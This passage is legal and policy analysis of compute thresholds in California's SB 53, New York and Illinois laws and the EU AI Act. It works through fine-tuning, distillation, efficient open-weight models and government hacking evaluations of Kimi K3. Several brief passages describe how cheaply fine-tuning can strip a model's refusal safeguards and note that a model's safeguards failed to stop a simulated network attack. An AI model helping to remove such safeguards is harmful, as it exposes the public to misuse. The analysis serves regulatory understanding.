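Few companies have publicly disclosed training models at this scale, according to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal news site. The transparency laws don't require companies to state training compute in their transparency reports, so even when a company accepts that it is covered, the public may not learn which of its models passed the threshold or by how much.

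When Epoch AI has no figures for a model's parameters, data or chips, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to performance on each benchmark, and uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. A model with an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 could therefore easily be below the threshold.

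Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, because the extra computing they do while answering a question raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Its list therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models also go through large amounts of reinforcement learning, which counts toward the legal total and is hard for outsiders to estimate.

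Another approach is to look at how many chips a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use. These estimates help identify who could train a frontier model, but they include capacity used for research and for running models for customers as well as for training. Together, the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so a less prominent company could rent enough for a training run of 10^26 operations without attracting much notice.

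The absence of a framework or transparency report is equally hard to interpret. The company may be below the compute threshold, have a frontier model it has not released, or be breaking the law. If it has published a transparency report but no framework, it may be in the lower tier. New York's list of registered developers will resolve some of this for large companies in 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies should be subject to these policies among the design choices for California's implementation of SB 53.

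## Fine-tuned models and companies that build on others' models

A company that only uses, hosts or licenses someone else's model is not a frontier developer, no matter how large the company or how powerful the model. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's act this way and also excludes companies that build applications on another developer's model. The same is true in California.

A bank that uses Claude to answer customers' questions therefore has no duties under the state laws. Giving a model instructions, documents to search or tools to use makes no difference, because none of this trains the model.

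It is less obvious whether these laws cover a company that trains an existing model further, because most of the compute used to train the finished model may have come from another developer.

### Whose compute counts

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model partly by the compute used to train it, including the original training run and any later material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Its definition of a frontier developer adds that "the person has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of compute to train the model. The two definitions lead to the same result when one company does all the training, but may lead to different results when one company trains a model and another modifies it.

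On the broadest reading, a company that modifies a model must count all the compute already used to train it. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and those include the original training run. A company that fine-tuned a frontier model for an afternoon would therefore be a frontier developer. Curl favours counting the original compute, and a reader makes the same argument in a comment on Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was pending.

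On the narrowest reading, "the developer" who modifies the model must be the one who first trained it. Compute supplied by another company would not count toward the total, which would restart from zero whenever a model passed to a new company.

The text best supports a reading between these two, in which a model's total includes everyone's compute, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount itself. The definition of a frontier model depends on how much compute went into the model, without specifying whose. The definition of a frontier developer depends on what "the person has used", and a company that downloads a model has not used the compute that produced it. If earlier developers' compute counted toward a company's own use, anyone who finished training a frontier model would automatically meet the use requirement, so the requirement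 would matter only for unfinished models.

This reading also fits the act's purpose. One of its findings refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill's main targets as "those who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power", which hardly fits a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model. A court could still choose the broadest reading, because the act calls for a liberal interpretation.

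Published accounts do not settle the question. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, describes the compute total as cumulative, but paraphrases the developer test in terms of what "the person intends to use". Out of Control counts only a company's own compute and concludes that a large company could avoid the act by licensing a model and customising it. That is usually right, but the post's conclusion that companies have no obligations if they fine-tune someone else's model is too broad, because a company that uses more than 10^26 operations to do so meets the test.

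The broadest reading would also be hard to apply. Curl points out that Alibaba did not disclose the compute behind Qwen, its family of open-weight models, so a company that fine-tunes one may not know whether the total exceeds 10^26 operations. Regulators would have the same problem. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. That would depend on the version of Qwen. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, so fine-tuning that model would not bring Airbnb under the act on any reading unless Airbnb itself added most of the 10^26 operations.

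### Four cases

The table applies the middle reading to four invented cases.

| Case | Total compute | Frontier model | Who has duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune another company's open-weight model, trained with 3 × 10^26 | 3.01 × 10^26 | Yes | The original developer, for its own version |
| A start-up adds 5 × 10^25 operations to another company's model, trained with 6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Nobody |
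| A software company adds 1.2 × 10^26 operations to another company's model, trained with 3 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Both companies, each for its own version |
| A developer adds 2 × 10^24 operations to its own model, trained with 3 × 10^26 | 3.02 × 10^26 | Yes | The developer |

The insurer has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, because it used only a hundredth of the threshold amount of computing power. On the broadest reading, however, an insurer with revenue above $500 million would be a large frontier developer and would need a published framework and summaries of catastrophic risk for a model that sorts insurance claims.

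The original developer does not have to publish a report on the insurer's version, but its duties still cover some of what happens after release. Catastrophic risk includes harm that a developer's "deployment" of a frontier model materially contributes to, and publishing the weights is deployment. If the developer is large and can foresee that other people will remove the model's safeguards, its framework should address that risk. If a modified copy later contributes to a catastrophe, the original developer may have to report the incident when it finds out.

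In the second case, the model passes 10^26 operations during the start-up's training, but neither company has used that much compute on its own. The model is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or report incidents. A single company that did all the training would have both duties.

The New York and Illinois laws may partly solve this problem, because both define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If the two companies had planned the training together, either state could argue that they were one person who used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Either state could also make this argument against a corporate group that splits its training between subsidiaries. The argument would not normally apply to a start-up that downloads a published model.

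The software company is a frontier developer on any of the three readings because it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own. The original model's size does not matter, so the company would have the same status if it had started from a small model trained with 10^24 operations.

The fourth developer was already covered, so the only question is whether its update needs a new transparency report.

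A company's status can also affect its duties for someone else's model. Suppose the software company later fine-tunes a rival's frontier model with 10^24 operations and sells the result, as the insurer did. SB 53 requires "a frontier developer" to publish a report before deploying a new frontier model, and does not specify that the developer must have trained it. The software company would therefore need to publish a report, although the insurer would not.

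The same clause, read literally, could apply to a frontier developer that only hosts a rival's model on its cloud service. A court would probably reject that reading. The duties to publish a framework and report incidents refer to the developer's own frontier models, and nothing in the act suggests that legislators wanted two companies to report on the same unmodified model.

### New York and Illinois

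The New York State Senate's text has the same two clauses as California's, so the four cases should have the same outcomes for any model with the necessary connection to New York.

Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one, without California's words "the person has used". The Illinois phrase could mean the computing power used in the person's own training or the total used to train the model. The first reading is more natural, since few people would say the insurer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. But the argument for counting inherited compute is stronger in Illinois than in California.

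The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, contained two sentences about modified models that do not appear in the enacted law. One excluded the original developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version" of its model. The other included the person who made the modified version, if that person met the definition of a frontier developer for that version.

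The omission of these sentences is weak evidence of what legislators intended. The sentence about modifiers referred back to the general definition, so it would not have settled whether inherited compute counts. The sentence about original developers had a more serious flaw because, read literally, it would have let a company that published a frontier model stop being a frontier developer as soon as someone else fine-tuned a copy.

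### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission expects such an effect when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the start-up in the second case, the threshold is:

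6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^25

The start-up used 5 × 10^25, two and a half times that amount. It is therefore a provider if it places the model on the EU market, even though it has no duties in California. The model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 is 11 times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The start-up must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception.

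The insurer would not become a provider. A third of its original model's compute is 10^26 operations, and it used 10^24.

The EU rule can also be more lenient than California's. If the software company added 1.2 × 10^26 operations to a model trained with 6 × 10^26, it would be a frontier developer in California but would fall below the EU's one-third threshold of 2 × 10^26. Such cases will become more common as the largest models grow, because California's threshold is fixed while the EU's rises with the compute used to train the original model. But the one-third rule is only a guide, so the Commission could still decide that such a large modification had significantly changed the model.

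The guidelines also set substitute thresholds for modifiers that do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The substitute is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. This lets companies apply the rule when the original developer keeps its figures secret, but the substitute can be stricter than the normal threshold. For example, a company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 is far below the normal threshold, but above the substitute that applies if it cannot find out or estimate the original figure.

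Under the AI Act's preamble, a company that modifies a model has a provider's duties only for the modification. It can, for example, add information about its changes and new training data to the original documentation. Covering modifiers is therefore easier to justify than it would be if they had to document the whole model again.

### SB 1047's test for fine-tuned models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, had a separate test for fine-tuned models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on that compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so a company that met the compute condition would also have met the cost condition.

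The test determined which company was responsible for the modified model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the original developer remained responsible until the fine-tuning reached the threshold, when responsibility passed to the company doing it. SB 53 has no such rule. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse, whereas SB 53 does not make them liable for it.

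The committee doubted that original developers could carry this responsibility. The fine-tuning threshold was nearly a third of the 10^26 operations needed for a covered model, so a developer could have remained responsible for its model after another company had trained it extensively. Much less training can change how a model behaves. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million used to train GPT-4.

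The bill as passed also seems to have had a drafting error. It gave the original developer duties for "covered model derivatives", but a fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold counted as one only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The insurer's 10^24 operations would have cost about $700,000, so its model would apparently have been neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, unless another part of the definition applied. The June version that the committee analysed had no cost condition for derivatives.

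SB 1047 would not have covered the start-up either. Its fine-tuning test applied only if the original model was already covered, and a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations was not. Even if the state had combined the two companies' compute under the main test, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $77 million, less than the required $100 million.

### When an update needs a new transparency report

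SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but it does not define that phrase. Instead, a large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough, and must follow that criterion. New York and Illinois have the same arrangement.

Whether an update needs a report can depend on the criterion in the developer's framework. In the fourth case, the developer added 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26, an increase of less than 1%. It would not have to report this update if its framework required reports only for updates that add at least 5% to the training compute. But it might have to under a framework that required a report whenever a model became materially better at cyberattacks, especially if it had used the compute for reinforcement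 learning on hacking tasks.

A compute criterion is easy to apply, but it can miss small training runs that make a model more dangerous. A criterion based on capabilities is closer to the purpose of the law, but the developer has to test each update to apply it. Either criterion could miss an update that makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests without making it more capable. A good framework would also treat a serious weakening of safeguards as a substantial modification.

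The framework should also specify which earlier version a developer must compare each new version with. A developer that adds 1% of the model's original compute every month will reach a 5% threshold after five months if it compares each version with the last one that had a report, but will never reach it if it compares each version only with the previous one.

A developer cannot avoid the duty by writing a framework under which no update is ever substantial, because the act expressly requires reports for some updates. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so they have to decide for themselves which updates are substantial. For many developers, the safest course is to publish a short report with each significant release. The act lets them include it in a system card or model card, which many developers already publish with their models.

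An update can count toward the compute threshold without requiring a new report. The total includes compute from any "material" modification, but an updated model needs a new report only if it is "substantially modified".

Out of Control also raised the concern that the original developer might have to publish a report when an unrelated company modified its model. The original developer might not know about the change, and whoever modified an open-weight model could be anonymous. The post proposed a sentence to rule out such a duty, but the final act does not contain it. The existing wording still gives a reasonable answer, because the duty to publish arises only when a frontier developer deploys the modified version. If an unrelated company modifies and releases a model by itself, the original developer has not deployed that version.

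It is less clear how these laws apply when a developer offers fine-tuning as a service. A customer supplies data, the developer trains a customised version of its model on its own computers, and the customer then uses it. The developer has probably deployed that version by making it available to a third party. Most customised versions make only small changes to the model and should not count as substantially modified, but the developer would be wise to address them in its framework.

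### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, now owned by SpaceX, did most of the training for its Composer models but started from another company's model. After Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, users found references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor then confirmed that it had built on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute went into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training.

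Moonshot said that Cursor accessed Kimi through a platform run by Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). Supplying such a platform should not by itself make Fireworks a frontier developer. If Cursor decided what to train and for how long, Cursor is the company that used the compute.

The proportions do not reveal how much compute Cursor used, but a rough estimate is possible. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumption for this example, the original training took:

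6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 5.8 × 10^24

If training Kimi took a quarter of the total computation, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, of which Cursor supplied 1.7 × 10^25. The total would have reached 10^26 only if Moonshot had trained Kimi on about 130 trillion tokens. Composer 2 is therefore very unlikely to be a frontier model, and Cursor probably had no duties for it under SB 53, however the law is read.

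Under EU rules, by contrast, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2 if it has placed the model on the EU market, because it used about three times as much compute as the original model, or nine times the one-third threshold. The rule depends only on this ratio, so the actual amounts don't matter. On the same assumption about tokens, the total compute is more than twice the 10^25 threshold, so the EU would presume that Composer 2 has systemic risk.

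In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which is built on the same base model. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute. That would put the total at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, still well below California's threshold.

Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times as much as Composer 2.5, the new model would take about 3.8 × 10^26 operations. It would then be a frontier model, and whichever company used more than 10^26 operations to train it would be a large frontier developer because of SpaceX's revenue. If the companies divided the training so that neither used that much, the problem of compute split between affiliates would arise.

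Even if SB 53 had covered Composer 2, Cursor would not have had to name Kimi in its transparency report, because the act does not require developers to disclose a model's origins. Without such a requirement, it is harder for customers and regulators to trace a risk in the original model to the products that other companies build on it.

### The argument over exempting modifiers

Curl argues that if inherited compute does not count, application developers could avoid SB 53 by building on open-weight models. He gives Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI as examples. Such companies could release models at or near the frontier with little oversight.

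The gap matters most when further training removes a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train the model to comply instead. This can take very little compute. For a model with 500 billion active parameters, fine-tuning on the 200,000 tokens in the committee's example would take:

6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^5 = 6 × 10^17

One A100 chip running at top speed performs that many operations in about half an hour. No practical compute threshold for modifiers would cover such a small change, nor would the EU's one-third rule. Counting inherited compute would cover it when the original was a frontier model, but would also cover every company that fine-tuned such a model for a harmless purpose.

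The main argument against covering modifiers is that small firms could not meet the duties. Out of Control argues similarly that compliance programmes are expensive for small frontier developers, and that exempting smaller firms can stop a law from protecting established companies. A small modifier may also know little about the original model's training data or earlier safety tests, which makes the risks harder to assess.

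This objection is strong against requiring everyone who modifies a model to publish a full framework, but much weaker against the basic duties. A small company could write the basic transparency report in a day, since it contains only a few facts about the model. SB 53 already requires the framework and risk summaries only from large developers. It is harder to decide what to require of a company like Airbnb, which has the money to meet the full duties but whose main business is not AI.

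Curl suggests counting a model's cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. His test would cover Google and Microsoft but leave out Airbnb. He acknowledges that it would create new ambiguities, and the Legislature would have to change the act's definitions to adopt it. This change would close the gap in the second case if the start-up's main business was developing AI.

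Curl's proposal would do little about anonymous people who deliberately remove safeguards, since they are unlikely to publish transparency reports. It would be more useful to regulate the original developer's decision to publish the weights. SB 53 already requires a framework that covers this decision if the model is a frontier model and its developer is large. The case for new duties is stronger for companies that sell modified frontier models to the public. The law could at least require them to name the model they started from and state whether they tested its safeguards again after training.

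*Out of Control*, which opposed SB 53's approach, predicted that large companies would come to use frontier AI mainly by customising other companies' models, and that California would then try to regulate the large companies too.

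## Capable models trained with less compute

Some of the most capable open-weight models were trained with a fifth or less of the state laws' threshold for a frontier model, which is 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth, and DeepSeek estimates that it is only three to six months behind the leading models. A developer whose models all stay below the threshold does not have to produce transparency reports or incident reports in California, New York or Illinois, even if one of those models is very good at hacking.

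### Estimates for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a strong model trained with little compute. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about 3% of the threshold. The table applies the same formula to newer models.

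| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |

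The V4 figures come from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the K2 figures from Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025). *Kimi K3* (2026) gives K3's active parameters, but the table assumes its token count is the same as V4-Pro's. Pretraining alone would have exceeded 10^26 operations only if Moonshot had trained K3 on about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times the assumed count.

Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B dates from 2024, so it is too old to show whether the company's current models exceed the threshold.

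All these figures leave out reinforcement learning, which counts under the state laws. To reach 10^26 operations, V4-Pro would have needed more than nine times its pretraining compute in later training, which is very unlikely. Moonshot's position is less certain because in October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If K3 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the extra training would have needed almost four times as many to reach the threshold. That is improbable, but this estimate depends on the assumed token count.

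V4-Pro is much closer to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its pretraining used 97% of that amount, so even a modest amount of later training would have put its total above the threshold.

### How capable these models are

On Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. When Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, it finished behind only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. But *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* reports that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line, and suggests that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

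The gap in hacking ability was wider. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that month. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The other test is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows the results for K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier) and the leading American models. The American models' ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

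| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the leading American models did so on about half the tasks. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulated network had no active defenders. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

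Three months later, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33% for K3. A version that Moonshot trained without removing hacking-related material solved 90.5%. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% in Moonshot's testing. V4.1-Flash succeeds the smallest model in the compute table. If DeepSeek used a similar amount of compute to train it, a model trained with a few percent of the threshold compute outscored K3.1 Pro.

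Moonshot's test isn't comparable with ExploitBench, and the company accepts that the best closed models are still ahead. But a jump from 33% to 81% in three months suggests that a developer whose model scores low at release could soon have one that scores much higher, while staying below the compute threshold.

### More efficient training

Developers can now train equally capable models with less compute by using better data, model designs and training methods. Moonshot measured K3's "scaling efficiency" at about 2.5 times that of K2, which it had released a year earlier. This means that 10^25 operations with K3's methods produce roughly the same capability as 2.5 × 10^25 operations with K2's.

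Part of the gain comes from how K3 handles long texts. In a standard model, certain layers compare each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work of those comparisons. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 replaces three-quarters of these layers with a kind whose work only doubles. K3 also consists largely of 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and uses just 16 of them for each token. Moonshot also attributes some of the improvement to how it chose and prepared its training data.

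Moonshot's figure is equivalent to efficiency doubling every nine months, but it compares only two models from one company, and the company may partly have been catching up with methods its rivals already used. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives a slower rate for the field as a whole, with efficiency often doubling every 16 months, but cites no source.

### How far the threshold drifts

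If efficiency doubles every 16 months, it improves by a factor of 2^(24/16), or about 2.8, in two years. A model trained in January 2028 would then need 3.5 × 10^25 operations to match one trained with 10^26 in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. If Moonshot's rate applied generally, the factor would be 2.5 squared, or 6.25, and the later model would need 1.6 × 10^25.

The threshold of 10^26 operations dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. *DeepSeek-V4* appeared within 32 months of that order. At the slower rate, V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 operations would be equivalent to about 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 2023, well below the threshold. At the faster rate, they would be equivalent to about 1.1 × 10^26, just above it. So it is uncertain whether models as capable as those the order was meant to cover already fall below the threshold.

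The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with more models crossing the threshold each year than the year before. Many of them will be far behind the leading models by then.

A fixed threshold can therefore become too high for one aim and too low for another. Legislators should lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to cover every model above a certain level of danger, but raise it as the biggest runs grow if they want to cover only the few models at the frontier. SB 53's findings support both aims, since they mention catastrophic risks from smaller companies' models and the wish to spare companies behind the frontier.

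### Distillation

A distilled model, which learns from a larger teacher's outputs, can stay far below the threshold even if the teacher was far above it. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of worked answers:

2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 10^24

A developer then trains a student with 50 billion active parameters on those answers and 19 trillion other tokens:

6 × 5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24

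The total is 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the state threshold, even if the developer counts the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. If the same company trained the teacher with more than 10^26 operations, it is already a frontier developer, but it needs no transparency report for the student. If it only bought access to a rival's teacher, it has no duties. The argument for counting inherited compute is weaker here than for fine-tuning, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights.

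Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the same way to avoid the EU's threshold, but notes that it may not work because the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities.

Developers can also distill a model without its owner's consent. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, has accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. This remains an allegation. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than in other areas. This is plausible because a student model learns little about hacking from a teacher model whose safeguards block such answers.

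Some developers now distill their own models as a normal stage of training. For K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, and combined their abilities in a single model. DeepSeek made V4 in a similar way. SB 53 doesn't settle whether its cumulative rule counts the teachers' training toward the final model's total. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, makes nine teachers from it with 4 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning each, and spends 5 × 10^24 on the final student. The final model's total is 7.5 × 10^25 without the teachers' training and 1.11 × 10^26 with it. A developer that did all the reinforcement learning on one model would clearly be over the threshold. California could argue that training the teachers was a step in training the final model.

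### Computing at the time of use

A model can also perform better if it uses more compute to answer, by reasoning longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash roughly matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests when allowed to reason at maximum length. The compute used to answer does not count toward a training threshold.

The amounts can be tiny compared with training. The testing institutes let K3 process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at the simulated network attack, which takes roughly:

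2 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 10^8 ≈ 2.1 × 10^19

This is about a millionth of K3's training compute in the table. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who made a few dozen attempts would probably succeed at least once against a similar, undefended network.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that inference compute, the computing used to run a model, could make regulation by training compute unworkable, since users could apply enough of it to make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be difficult, because the total would depend on how people used the model. A developer cannot know that in advance, and with an open-weight model it may never find out.

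The paper also acknowledges that someone who gave 100,000 times the usual computing to a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of most of it. DeepSeek's results show limits too, as V4-Flash still trails V4-Pro on factual knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, write in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that models with more training compute tend to do better for any fixed amount of computing at the time of use.

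### The case for a compute threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds treat compute as only a rough measure of danger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models that deserve more attention. Arnold and Bernardo compare them to speed limits, which are also useful despite being somewhat arbitrary. They argue that compute is hard to manipulate and that most developers can easily tell whether they are above or below a threshold, because training runs tend to differ by factors of ten.

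Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a new danger will probably appear first in one of the models trained with the most compute, because those have consistently been the leading language models. Duties on those models would therefore give the public and the government some warning before models trained with less compute catch up.

The joint evaluation of K3 supports this, since the leading American models were far better at hacking. But by Epoch AI's average, the warning lasts only about seven months, and it helps only if somebody acts on it, because a report about the first dangerous model imposes no duties on the developer of the next one.

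### The objections

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that smaller, specialised models might become "equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered, so the bill would make the public feel safer than it was (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it for critical decisions, in risky settings or with sensitive data.

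A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. His second objection is much weaker against SB 53, because publishing a framework is a far lighter burden than SB 1047's safety duties. His first objection applies equally to both bills. If anything, the hacking scores of 2026 have strengthened it, although the models with those scores are general-purpose, not the specialised ones he had in mind.

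Hooker (2024), a computer scientist, makes the most detailed case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so nobody can know where to set a threshold. Her examples include Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. She also objects that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

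Some of her evidence is about parameter counts rather than compute. A small model trained on enough text can take more compute to train than a larger one, as the European Commission's reference models show. Her comparisons are therefore weaker evidence about compute thresholds than they seem, although the broader trend toward efficiency is real.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A threshold set at the top 5% of 200 models would cover ten, however large training runs became. This would keep the law focused on the frontier, but a developer could not be sure of its status before training unless the percentile were based on the previous year's models. If the percentile used compute alone, the threshold would also rise with the largest training runs and exclude even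 more of the efficient models, so the law would have to rely on the risk index to cover them.

Reason Foundation is less critical. It supports SB 53's narrow scope but warns that a fixed threshold will miss powerful new models trained with less compute while still covering older, inefficient ones.

### Compute as a first filter

The usual reply is that compute should only be a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also says this may be the best use of compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all. Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to debate whether compute or capability thresholds are better, because regulators need both.

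Using a compute threshold as a first filter addresses the complaint about covering harmless models, provided that a second stage can release them. It would still miss dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines those. The threshold should therefore be low, with light consequences for the models above it.

SB 53, by contrast, has a high threshold, and crossing it triggers duties immediately, with no later test that could release a model. A large developer's own framework is the closest thing to a second stage, but it only adjusts how the developer treats its frontier models, so it does not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The EU comes closer to covering capable models trained with less compute, because it can designate models below its threshold.

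### Alternatives to training compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose, then weighing the same practical criteria that SB 53 sets for its yearly reviews. The table compares five alternatives on two of these criteria, timing and external verification.

| Test | Would include | Would miss | When the developer knows | Can outsiders check it? |
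|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Any model with a high enough score | Dangers that the tests don't measure | After training | Yes, with access to the model |
| Training cost | The most expensive runs | Efficient models, and more of them as chips get cheaper | Before training | Rarely |
| Distillation clause | Students of very large models | Efficient models that had no such teacher | Before training | Rarely |
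| Number of users | Popular models, even weak ones | Unreleased and specialist models | After release | Partly |
| Research spending | All models from big spenders | Models from low-cost laboratories | Usually before training | If the company publishes accounts |

Capability tests come closest to measuring the risk itself, and there is precedent for using tests in law, such as the American limits on lead in children's products, which rely on laboratory tests. The difficulty is deciding which AI tests to trust, because different tests can rank the same models differently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, but trailed both on ExploitBench.

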